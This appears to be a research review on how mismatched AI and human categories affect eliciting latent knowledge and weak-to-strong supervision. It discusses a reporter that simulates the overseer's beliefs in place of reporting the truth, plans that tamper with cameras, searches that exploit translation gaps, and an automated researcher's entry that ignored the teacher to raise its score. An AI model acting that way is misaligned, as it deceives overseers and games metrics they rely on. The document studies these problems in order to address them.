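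These results don't cover the most capable systems. The paper's examples of what the lens finds come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that newer ones have surpassed, and the comparisons with human categories and with doctors are older. AlphaZero and KataGo are far stronger than any person, but only at board games. None of these studies takes a task on which a leading general model of 2026 outperforms human experts and measures how much of an expert's classification the model's internal state leaves undetermined.

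## What would crosscutting mean for ontology identification?

If the overseer's categories are unions of the AI's, a correct translation between the two ontologies exists, but her labels may not be enough to find it. If the two sets of categories crosscut, some AI categories have no correct translation. The translation's average error may be small, but a search for high-scoring plans can concentrate on the cases the translation gets wrong.

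### The SmartVault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that operates a high-security building, the SmartVault, to protect a diamond. The building has too many moving parts for its owner to follow what the AI does. The AI includes a predictor, which takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The owner judges whether predicted footage looks good, developers train a model to imitate her judgements, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted footage the model rates highly. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look good.

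To predict that a camera will still show a diamond after a thief tampers with the camera, an AI predictor has to represent the tampering in some form. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI to report such information. The simplest proposal adds a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer and hope it also answers honestly in harder cases.

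Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the owner's. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, while the owner thinks only of "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translator finds the point where the predictor places the diamond and looks up which of the owner's categories includes that point. Her categories are unions of the predictor's states, so this is nesting. A human simulator uses only the actions and the footage, and works out what the owner would conclude from them.

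In the training cases the owner can tell what happened, so both reporters give the same answers and training doesn't favor either one. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the human simulator fits her labels better because it reproduces them. She most needs the truth when the AI finds a form of tampering she can't detect, and in those cases the two reporters give different answers.

Nesting guarantees that a correct dictionary exists but doesn't determine which one it is. The predicted footage is part of the predictor's state, so "the owner would believe the diamond is safe" is a union of the predictor's states, just as "the diamond is safe" is. More generally, an AI category without any labelled examples could be assigned to either of the overseer's two categories. With ten such AI categories, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 dictionaries fit all her labels, and only one is correct.

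### Trying to select the direct translator

Better data would rule out some reporters. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label what happened. If people know of a hundred flaws in the camera's software, an observer may not think of the one the operator used, so a reporter that simulates the observer will get some of these cases wrong. A reporter that checks for all hundred flaws will get them right, but it will still miss tampering that depends on physics nobody understands.

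Developers could also penalise features that they expect only the human simulator to have. A penalty on complexity seems to favour the direct translator, which needs only definitions of the owner's concepts, while the simulator needs a model of how she reasons. But the definitions may get longer as the predictor's ontology grows, while the model of her reasoning stays the same size, so the penalty could favour the simulator if the predictor is large enough.

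Another proposal penalises reporters that rely on what the predictor computes last. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has inferred that a thief takes the diamond, but the human simulator usually needs the predicted footage, which is computed later. Christiano and colleagues gave a counterexample in which a thief tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor may then infer that the owner will believe the diamond is safe before it infers whether the diamond is safe.

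The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories the owner would find plausible.

None of the proposals in the 2021 report works in every conceivable case. Christiano nevertheless estimated about a 50 per cent chance that a solution that works even in the worst case is possible.

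### Translating features and beliefs

Lang and Forré use a model of the overseer's beliefs to infer her values from her feedback. They describe her ontology as a list of features, such as simplicity, each present in a behaviour x to some degree. If λᵢ(x) is the actual strength of feature i, εᵢ(x) is the strength she believes it has, and rᵢ is how much she likes it, then

value of x = Σ λᵢ(x) rᵢ

feedback on x = Σ εᵢ(x) rᵢ

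Developers who know the overseer's beliefs can solve the feedback equations for her values r. They can then evaluate any behaviour by its actual features, including those she missed.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a reviewer fails to notice a vulnerability in a program. The table shows the feature strengths she believes four programs have. The last column shows her feedback using illustrative values of −10 for vulnerabilities, −5 for syntax errors, 1 for simplicity and 4 for validity.

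| Program | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −7 |
| D | 0 (actually 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Program D shows that she values validity at 4, and A and B then give her values for syntax errors and simplicity. But she doesn't believe any of the programs has a vulnerability, so the feedback fits any value for vulnerabilities, even a positive one. Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for the differences in value that feedback can't settle. If developers ignored her beliefs and used D's actual features, they would wrongly conclude that she values vulnerabilities at 0.

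The ambiguity disappears if she also reviews a program with a vulnerability she does notice. If its only other feature is a validity of 1, her feedback is −6, so she must value vulnerabilities at −10. She still misses the vulnerability in D, but this no longer matters because the developers know she missed it.

In practice, developers don't have a list of the overseer's features, so Lang and Forré ask when developers can use the AI's features instead. A linear ontology translation is a fixed table of weights that turns the AI's feature strengths into the overseer's for every possible behaviour. It is compatible with her beliefs if the same weights also turn a version of her beliefs written in the AI's features into her actual beliefs. If a compatible translation exists, the AI's model covers hers, meaning that for any values she might have, some values on the AI's features give the same feedback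 and the same evaluation of every behaviour. The converse also holds if her values could be any numbers at all.

This is a linear form of the coarsening assumption. Suppose each AI feature is 1 when the situation is in a particular AI cell and 0 otherwise. Any weighted sum of these features gives every situation in a cell the same number, so it can reproduce the category "safe" only if "safe" is a union of cells. With richer features, linear translation requires more than coarsening, because a category such as parity can be a function of the AI's features without being a weighted sum of them.

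Lang and Forré assume that a sufficiently capable AI allows an exact translation. They point out that an overseer might care about the truth of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and that only a vastly superhuman AI could represent the answer. This explains why the AI must be capable, but not why capability would be enough. They also cite evidence that language models represent many human concepts linearly, but this is better evidence for an approximate translation of those concepts than for an exact translation of every human concept.

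Their practical proposal uses a human simulator. Developers would prompt the AI to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier and less capable version of it, and fit weights that predict the overseer's feedback from the resulting internal states. They would then apply the same weights to the full AI's ordinary states, so that the evaluation depends on what the full AI knows. Lang and Forré call this step speculative, partly because a prompt might change what the AI writes without making its internal states resemble the overseer's beliefs.

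Even when the translation is exact, using a more detailed model that covers the overseer's ontology can make her values harder to infer. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the overseer's own. In their example, a hand can press a button on a two-by-two grid. The overseer doesn't care about the scene's orientation, and from where she watches, a scene looks the same as its top-to-bottom mirror image. A model that treats the two as different features could reward pressing in one and penalise it equally in the other, and her feedback would be the same. Developers can remove this ambiguity by requiring mirror images to have equal value, but only if they already know that she doesn't care about the difference.

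### A cell with no correct translation

Christiano and colleagues also consider ontologies that don't nest. For example, an AI might predict social trends from principles that don't involve individual people. They worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which neither ontology is simply a more detailed version of the other. Crosscutting partitions are a simple model of such mismatches.

In the six-state example, the overseer's "safe" is {1,2,3} and the AI's cells are {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}. The cell {3,4} has no correct translation, because state 3 is safe and state 4 isn't. If the translator calls the whole cell safe, it is wrong about one of the six states, and one of the four states it approves is unsafe.

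These rates apply to states drawn at random, but a planner doesn't choose at random. Suppose it draws n approved states and keeps the one that scores highest on some other measure, such as speed. If the score depends only on the AI's category and {3,4} scores highest, the chosen state is unsafe with probability ½ × (1 − (1/2)ⁿ). If the score depends on the exact state and state 4 scores highest, the probability is 1 − (3/4)ⁿ.

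| States compared | Chance of an unsafe choice if {3,4} scores highest | Chance of an unsafe choice if state 4 scores highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 44% | 58% |
| 10 | 50% | 94% |

An AI that can't tell state 3 from state 4 can't aim for state 4 directly. But developers can still find it by trial and error, if they run many plans and keep those with the best results. An opponent can find it too, like the one that steered a Go program into positions with circular groups.

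Greater capacity makes this kind of error rarer but doesn't necessarily protect against it. Suppose the overseer wants a number between 0 and 1 to stay below 1/2, and the AI divides that range into 101 equal cells. If the translator approves the middle cell and every cell below it, less than 1 per cent of the approved range is above 1/2. But if higher numbers score better, the best of 500 random approved numbers is above 1/2 about 99 per cent of the time. It exceeds 1/2 by at most 0.005, which may be harmless. When a distinction is missing, there is no such bound on how bad the chosen state can be.

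Solving ELK wouldn't remove this problem. Christiano and colleagues count a reporter's answer as a failure only if the AI knows that it is wrong. If the AI has no information that distinguishes state 3 from state 4, an honest reporter can say only that {3,4} has a 50 per cent chance of being safe.

### Probabilistic translation

A translator can use such probabilities, as de Blanc (2011) does in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His agent has a goal that its programmers defined in an ontology they understand, and it then adopts a more accurate ontology. De Blanc constructs a map φ that gives, for each new state, a probability for each old one. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states, weighted by these probabilities:

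value(new) = Σ φ(old | new) × value(old)

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc looks for φ and a second map in the opposite direction. If the agent translates its position from the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict the result of a move, and translates the prediction back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts. The same should hold with the models swapped, and for predictions of what the agent will see. A search program adjusts both maps to minimise the total mismatch.

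In the best of ten runs, the two end squares of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one, and the second and fourth squares matched the old second and third. The middle square matched the old second square with probability 0.503 and the old third with probability 0.496. The agent's goal carried over to the new corridor, because the right-hand square still had a value of 1 and the others 0.

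This goal was easy to translate because it didn't depend on the middle square. If the agent had wanted to be anywhere in the right half of the corridor, the middle square would have had a value of about 0.5. The map also loses the most information at the middle square. If an agent there translates its position into the old ontology and back, it assigns only a 28 per cent probability to being there.

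In the corridor, the probabilities don't describe real uncertainty, since the old model was wrong and there is no fact about which of its squares the middle one "really" is. In the cell {3,4}, they describe how often the state is unsafe, so it is reasonable to value the cell by averaging as long as the frequencies stay the same. Suppose a safe state is worth 1 and an unsafe one −0.5. The cell is then worth 0.25 on average, and an agent whose best alternative is worth 0 should accept it. But if a search keeps selecting state 4, the true value falls towards −0.5 while the translated value stays at 0.25.

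De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large ontologies. It also fits the map to the structure of the two models without accounting for the stakes. For an overseer who worries about disasters, a small error in the probability of a dangerous state could matter more than a large error elsewhere.

### Adding the distinction to the AI

The most direct repair is to teach the AI the overseer's distinction, which gives it the common refinement of the two partitions. In the six-state example, the AI would then have four cells instead of three, {1,2}, {3}, {4} and {5,6}, which adds 1/3 bit on average to the description of a state. If its cells were {1,4}, {2,5} and {3,6}, each of the six states would need its own cell, which adds 1 bit. Adding 20 yes-or-no concepts could multiply the number of cells by about a million, but would add at most 20 bits to the description of each situation.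 For an AI with plenty of capacity, this is a small increase.

It is harder to say where the AI would get the information. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) distinguishes changes in a model's level of detail from changes in context. A more detailed description of a pointing finger doesn't determine whether the gesture is insulting, because that depends on the local culture.

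Even if the information is available, the AI has to learn where the overseer draws her boundary. When the ontologies nest, the AI already has categories that separate the cases she cares about, and the direct translator can use them. It has no such categories inside {3,4}, so it would have to learn the boundary from her labels, including the mistaken ones. Developers could avoid copying her mistakes if they had evidence that doesn't depend on her judgement, such as records of which programs later leaked data.

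### Refusing to act on split cells

A cautious translator returns "cannot tell" for {3,4}, and the AI then takes no action that would lead there. This prevents a search from exploiting the cell, but it also rules out state 3, which is safe.

Caution makes the translator refuse few questions when the problem is boundary mismatch, but very many when a distinction is missing. With 101 cells on the interval, it would refuse to answer about 1 per cent of the time. With the cells {1,4}, {2,5} and {3,6}, it would never answer, because every cell contains a safe state and an unsafe one.

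Developers also have to discover which cells are split. Suppose 1 per cent of the situations in a cell are unsafe, and the overseer correctly labels a random sample of 100 situations from that cell. There is a 37 per cent chance that the sample will contain no unsafe situations, making the cell look entirely safe. With 300 labels, the chance falls to 5 per cent. But checking an AI's thousands of cells this way would take a great many labels, and the search might still find a cell whose unsafe situations her sample had missed.

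### Teaching the overseer

The overseer could instead learn the AI's categories, as the chess grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's. She could then see which of the AI's categories cross her boundary and decide how the AI should treat them. She would need to study only those categories, which matters if her capacity is small. Learning them wouldn't help anyone tell state 3 from state 4.

The overseer might also decide that the AI's categories serve her purpose better than her own. A patient who wants a cure, for example, doesn't need the concept of "dropsy". This doesn't work if she cares about the distinction her own categories make.

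Christiano and colleagues doubt that people could always keep up with an AI's understanding. A system that predicts how proteins fold might cost far less to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way, so developers who insisted on explanations could fall behind those who didn't. They also consider searching for the change to a person's model of the world that would most improve her predictions. In the worst case, the best model would not contain familiar concepts such as "diamond" and "robber", so she would predict the camera footage very well but could not use the model to tell whether her diamond was safe.

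### Does extending a concept require the overseer's values?

Some alignment researchers have argued that an automatic method can't safely extend a person's concept to new cases unless it already has information about her values. Suppose a method always produces a reporter that never wrongly answers "yes", and that correctly answers "yes" in at least one case beyond those she can label. Developers could add the new cases to the labelled ones and run the method again. If they can always find a predictor with the necessary information, they could repeat this until the method covers every case, including those where she would have to decide what her concept should mean. Her labels answered only factual questions, so it is unclear where the method would get information about that decision.

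For example, suppose a surgical robot could turn a dog into its exact mirror image. All its organs would work, but it would starve, because its body couldn't use food made of ordinary molecules. An owner who asked only whether the dog would be healthy might get the answer "yes". But a mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original, and rotating either one would do no harm. To identify which of these changes matter, the reporter needs information about what people want from dogs and diamonds.

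One reply is that the reporter doesn't have to settle every case. It could answer "ambiguous", and the AI could choose a plan for which the answer is clearly "yes". Christiano and colleagues similarly leave out border cases and consider only unambiguously wrong answers. The critics respond that finding where the clear cases end also requires knowledge of the overseer's values. But the reporter could stop well before that point, for instance by answering only when the answer follows logically from cases the overseer has already judged. The critics don't prove that such a method is impossible, and they found no formal contradiction in the idea.

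The argument doesn't depend on crosscutting. Even if an AI could distinguish mirror-image dogs from ordinary ones perfectly, and its categories refined every distinction the owner has ever made, she would still have to decide whether "healthy" includes mirror-image dogs.

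## What would crosscutting mean for weak-to-strong supervision?

In weak-to-strong supervision, developers train a stronger model, the student, on the labels of a weaker supervisor, the teacher, without explicitly translating between their ontologies. They hope the student will extend the teacher's concept to cases the teacher can't judge. If their categories crosscut, the student may disagree with the teacher even about the cases it was trained on. This disagreement is an improvement if the labels were mistaken reports of a fact, but a loss if they expressed what the teacher values.

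### The 2023 experiment

To study how people might supervise AIs more capable than themselves, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small language model in place of the person and a larger one in place of the AI. The models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest.

The researchers first fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, which means that they trained it further on one particular task. The small model then labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and they fine-tuned the large model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a copy of the large model on correct labels, and its accuracy served as a ceiling. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

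PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

For example, if the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 per cent and the ceiling model 80 per cent, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that copies all the teacher's labels, including the mistakes, has a PGR of 0.

Students almost always did better than their teachers, but how much better depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest teachers, but sometimes more than 40 per cent when the two models were close in size. When predicting which of a chatbot's answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent.

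The most effective change on the language questions was to reward the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For chess, using a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one, helped.

Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model already has good representations of many tasks before fine-tuning, so the labels only have to identify the intended task. In terms of categories, the student learns a union of its own cells that fits the labels, but not any mistakes that no such union can reproduce. In line with this, larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them.

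Human supervision may work less well than the experiment suggests. Future AIs will probably be very good at predicting what people think, which would make human mistakes easier to copy than a small model's. The student models had also been trained on a lot of human writing about tasks like these, whereas a superhuman AI's knowledge may not appear in any text.

### Nearly closing the gap

By 2026, researchers were reporting a PGR close to 1 on some tasks. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) scores how far to trust each of the teacher's labels and uses the scores to filter the training data. In tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students trained on the filtered data matched and sometimes surpassed students trained on correct labels.

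In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better methods. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the task was again predicting which chat answers people prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 within five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), their best method also scored 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code. But one of the successful methods raised the score by only half a point when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and that gain could have been chance.

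This search relied on a server that held the correct labels. The copies could submit predictions as often as they liked, and the server returned the PGR each time. An overseer whose AI has surpassed her on a task has no such server. A high PGR also doesn't show that the student learned anything from its teacher. On the mathematical task, one copy noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. The researchers disqualified that entry.

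### True but coarse labels

If the teacher's categories are coarsenings of the student's, her labels can all be correct and still omit something important. Suppose a reviewer labels programs only as "passes the tests" or "fails the tests", and a few of the programs that pass contain a back door. The student may be able to tell which ones, but passing programs get the same label with or without a back door, so it isn't trained to avoid back doors.

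*Efficient Algorithms for Learning from Coarse Labels* (Fotakis, Kontonis and colleagues, 2021) works out when a learner can recover fine categories from coarse labels. In its model, each example belongs to one of k fine categories, but the learner sees only which cell the example falls in under a partition of those categories, drawn at random from a fixed collection. For example, half of a set of animal pictures might go to a dog expert, who names the breed of each dog but labels every cat "cat", and the other half to a cat expert, who does the reverse.

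The condition for success uses total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. A collection of partitions preserves information to degree α if, for any two distributions over the fine categories,

TV(coarse labels from the first, coarse labels from the second) ≥ α × TV(first, second).

For the two experts, α is 1/2. Fotakis and colleagues proved that if α is above zero, a learner with enough coarse labels can do nearly as well as one with fine labels. This holds for any method that needs only averages over the examples, which covers most of machine learning. The number of labels in their theorem grows with k⁴/α².

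A single reviewer with the categories {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} has an α of zero. Her labels would be the same if every case were in state 1 as if every case were in state 2, so collecting more of them wouldn't help. They give only one number, the share of cases in {1,2,3}, but describing how often each of six states occurs takes five. Estimating these frequencies would therefore take at least five reviewers with two categories each. Five reviewers who divide the states after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively would be enough, with an α of 1/5. If every reviewer labelled every case, three reviewers with well-chosen pairs of categories would be enough, because three two-way labels can distinguish eight states.

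A strong student usually has the fine categories already, so it needs labels only to learn which of them the overseer would object to. It can't learn this from more labels by the reviewer who only runs tests, but it might from a few by a security specialist who can recognise a back door.

Nesting does help the student to correct random errors. Suppose the reviewer mislabels 20 per cent of programs at random, and the student sees nine labelled programs from each of its cells. If the student adopts the majority label in each cell, it will mislabel only about 2 per cent of cells. But if the reviewer mislabels every program in some cell, the majority label there will be wrong too.

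### Why different features can help

A model tends to give the same wrong answer whenever it sees the same input, so its mistakes are mostly not random. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how a student can still remove many of its teacher's mistakes if the two use different features. In the paper's example, the task is to recognise the make of a car. A teacher that has learned from a limited number of examples with noisy labels might go by the shape of the body, and will have picked up some wrong associations between shapes and makes. For a student that goes by the logo, these mistakes act like random noise because they are unrelated to the logo, so they average out with enough of the teacher's labels.

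In the mathematical version, the teacher predicts a number from a weighted sum of d_w features, after training on n examples with noisy labels. It then labels N new examples, and the student fits those labels with a weighted sum of its own d_s features. The overlap between the two sets of features, d_sw, is 0 if they are entirely unrelated and equals the smaller of d_s and d_w if one set can express everything in the other. The variance is the part of the error that comes from the noise in the original labels. For the student, it is roughly proportional to

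d_sw/n + (d_s/N) × (d_w − d_sw)/n

and for the teacher to d_w/n. The first term comes from the shared features, where the student copies the teacher's errors however many labels it sees. The second comes from features that only the teacher uses, and it shrinks as N grows.

Suppose the teacher has 100 features and the student 20, with n = 1,000 and N = 10,000. The teacher's variance is 0.1. If the teacher's features can express all of the student's, the overlap d_sw is 20 and the student's variance is about 0.020. If the overlap is only 2, the student's variance falls to about 0.0022. The exact formula uses n − d_w − 1 instead of n, which raises all three values by 11 per cent.

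The formula gives a different result if the student's features can express all of the teacher's, which is a linear version of the coarsening claim. With 200 student features that include the teacher's 100, d_sw is 100 and the student's variance is 0.1, the same as the teacher's. This is because the student learns to reproduce the teacher's predictions exactly. In this model, the student can improve on the teacher by reducing variance only if it lacks some of the teacher's features.

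This advantage depends on the assumption that both models can represent the correct answer almost perfectly. Shape and logo are different features, but either is enough to identify the make of a car. A low overlap wouldn't help a student that had no feature revealing the make. When Dong and colleagues reduced the noise in a simulation until it was no larger than the models' errors in representing the task, the student could fail to beat its teacher. The theory therefore covers models that use different features to recognise the same concept, but not a student that can't represent the distinction in the teacher's labels.

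### Misfit and similarity

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the student's improvement to its misfit, meaning its remaining error on the teacher's labels after training. With squared error, they proved that

student's true error ≤ teacher's true error − misfit.

If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. The proof resembles Pythagoras's theorem. The student picks the function closest to the teacher's labels from those it can represent. If it can represent the correct function, the lines from the student's function to the teacher's and to the correct one meet at a right angle or wider, so the squared distance between the teacher's function and the correct one is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. The functions the student can represent must form a convex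 set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This is true if training adjusts only the network's last layer. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, with a different measure of misfit.

A teacher's accuracy is therefore an imperfect guide to how useful her labels are. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, compare two situations in which the teachers' average squared error is 5. The student's error is only 3 in the situation where the teachers' largest errors are of a kind the student can't represent, because the student filters those errors out. In the other situation, it is 6.

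Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare models' answers instead of their features. If two models are each right on 90 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are unrelated, they will still agree on 82 per cent. The researchers correct for this by calculating

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

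Two such models that agree on 91 per cent of the questions therefore have a similarity of 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives each answer. Across 12 pairs of models, students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their teachers. Goel and colleagues also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike, so strong models may gain less from teaching one another.

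### A teacher's boundary at 0.6

All these results measure the gain against a correct answer that doesn't depend on the teacher. To see how much this matters, suppose each situation is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The teacher labels it "high" if it is above 0.6 and "low" otherwise. The student divides the interval into thirds, the best three cells for guessing the number, and can't add a boundary.

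The student's middle cell runs from 1/3 to 2/3, and 80 per cent of the labels in it are "low". The student therefore calls the whole cell low and puts its boundary at 2/3. It disagrees with the teacher about numbers between 0.6 and 2/3, or one case in 15.

| | If the correct boundary is 2/3 | If the correct boundary is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's accuracy | 93.3% | 100% |
| Student's accuracy | 100% | 93.3% |
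| Agreement between them | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| PGR | 1 | 1 |

If the number is a temperature and "high" means that a machine will fail, the correct boundary might be 2/3. The teacher has misjudged where the danger begins, and the student corrects her. If the number is a plan's level of risk and "high" means more risk than she is willing to accept, the correct boundary is 0.6. She can't be wrong about this in the same way, and the student has replaced her standard with one that suits its own categories. The training data and the trained student are identical in both cases. If the correct boundary were between 0.6 and 2/3, the student would be more accurate than the teacher above 0.633 and less accurate below it.

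PGR doesn't distinguish the two cases either. If the teacher's labels are correct by definition, the ceiling model trains on the same labels as the student and ends up with the same boundary. The student and the ceiling model are both 6.7 points less accurate than the teacher, and dividing −6.7 by −6.7 gives a PGR of 1.

The misfit is also the same. A student that minimises squared error predicts 0, 0.2 and 1 in its three cells, where 1 stands for "high", and its misfit is 0.053. If the correct boundary is 2/3, the teacher's error is 0.067 and the student's is 0.013, so the student has improved by exactly the misfit, as Charikar and colleagues' theorem predicts. If the correct boundary is 0.6, the teacher's error is zero and the student's is 0.053, so the student is worse by exactly the misfit. The theorem doesn't apply in this case because the student can't represent the correct function.

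The effect is more serious when the student lacks a distinction that the teacher makes. If the student's cells are {1,4}, {2,5} and {3,6} and the teacher labels {1,2,3} "safe", half the labels in every cell are "safe", so the student can only answer "50 per cent". Its misfit is 0.25, far larger than in the interval example. Charikar and colleagues raise the idea of looking for teachers whose labels a strong student fits badly, since a large misfit can mean a large gain. But it could also mean that the student has no category for what the overseer cares about.

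### Training choices that depend on the target

A real student is less rigid than the one in the interval example, because fine-tuning can change its features. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, fine-tuning a large model on a weak teacher's imperfect labels made the correct concept easier to extract. They trained linear readouts on correct labels for some of the language tasks, using the model's final layer. The readouts averaged 72 per cent accuracy without the fine-tuning and 78 per cent with it, compared with 82 per cent for a model fully fine-tuned on correct labels.

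With enough training, however, a student can also learn the teacher's exact boundary. Burns and colleagues expect that a student with unlimited data would copy its teacher perfectly. On the preference task, students much larger than their teachers often improved at first, then got worse during their first pass through the labels as they began to copy their teachers' mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on this task and 15 on the language questions. But if the teacher's boundary of 0.6 is correct by definition, stopping early leaves the student's boundary at 2/3, and the developers should train it for longer.

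Rewarding the student's confidence in its own predictions has the same drawback. It helps the student resist both wrong labels and correct labels that don't fit its categories. Filtering can have this drawback too. One of the methods the copies of Claude found, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the labels that best fit the student's internal representation. Among other things, it checks whether examples that the student places close together have the same label. In the interval example, the "high" labels between 0.6 and 2/3 are a minority in the student's middle cell, so such a filter would tend to remove them, even though they are the only labels that show the teacher's boundary isn't at 2/3.

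If the teacher's verdicts are the target, the natural score is how often the student agrees with them. Burns and colleagues also measured this, to study copying. After ordinary fine-tuning, agreement was high, often well above the teacher's own accuracy. It fell as students got larger, and fell further when the researchers rewarded confidence. In a few of the most successful cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the labels it had trained on, and scoring by agreement would rank these cases among the worst.

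This is only indirect evidence about human values. A small model's mistakes may follow no pattern useful to a larger model, while a person's values are connected with much else that she says and does. A student model trained on human writing might therefore learn where she draws a concept's boundary more easily than it learns a small model's errors.

### What benchmarks with known answers can test

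On a benchmark with known answers, any disagreement with those answers counts as a mistake, whether it's the teacher's or the student's. Such a benchmark can test whether a student corrects a teacher's factual errors, but not whether the student would preserve a standard that belongs to the teacher, because the teacher's verdicts don't determine the score.

Tests that use human preferences come closer, but their teacher is usually a small model that predicts people's preferences, not its own. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) directly compares such a teacher with people. The researchers trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on 30 per cent of a set of human preferences about answers to questions on baking, engineering, philosophy and academic life. They then trained larger models on the remaining questions, using either people's own choices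 or the small model's labels. A separate preference model scored the results. The average score was 53.9 per cent with human labels, 55.8 with the small model's labels and 56.6 with a version that takes the small model's confidence into account.

These results make sense if each person's choice is a noisy sign of what people in general prefer, since a model that predicts the choices smooths out some of the noise. But if the aim is to serve a particular person with unusual taste, the same smoothing removes what makes her different. We can't tell from the scores whether this happened, because they come from another model's predictions and not from the people who made the choices.

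When the overseer's verdict is also the score, she can favour students that resemble her. Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen model 41. So a student that differs from its overseer may learn more from her labels and still receive a lower score from her. That lower score reflects bias if the question is factual, but it is correct if the question is about her own standard and the student departs from it.

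### Finding out which case applies

Li and Cai prove that no one can tell from a teacher's labels alone whether the teacher is always right or makes systematic errors, even with unlimited unlabelled examples. An equal and opposite change in the supposed errors can offset any change in the supposed truth, which leaves the labels the same. In one of their examples, training a student on a teacher's labels reduces the average squared error by 3 if one function is correct and increases it by 1 if another is. The labels and the trained student are the same in both cases, so someone without any correct labels can do no better than guess whether the training helped.

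However, the missing information can be small. Let g be the teacher's label, s the student's prediction and f the correct answer, each written as a number. If avg stands for the average over all cases, the reduction in squared error from using the student instead of the teacher is

avg(g²) − avg(s²) − 2 × avg(f × (g − s)).

Developers can calculate the first two terms without knowing the truth. In the interval example, these terms are 0.400 and 0.347, which differ by 0.053. Only the last term depends on f. It is zero if the correct boundary is 2/3, so the student's error is lower by 0.053. It is 0.107 if the correct boundary is 0.6, so the student's error is higher by 0.053. Li and Cai show that the number of correct labels needed depends on how many such averages are unknown and how precisely one must estimate them, not on how many features the student has. Their results assume squared error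 and a student whose predictions are a linear function of the labels, which excludes full fine-tuning of a neural network.

Most of the useful labels are for cases where the teacher and the student disagree, and developers can find these by comparing their answers. In the interval example, 300 randomly chosen cases would include only about 20 disputed ones, so checking just those 20 takes much less work. For a question of fact, developers should check the answers against something other than the teacher's judgement, such as whether the machine later failed. For a question of value, the teacher has to judge the cases again, with more time and better information. If she changes most of her answers, the student had found her mistakes, and if she keeps them, it had not learned her standard. She should do this before she sees the student's answers, because otherwise she might defer to the more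 capable model.

Rechecking doesn't work if she can't understand the disputed cases even with more time. Later events may still settle a factual question, but they can't show how much risk she should accept.

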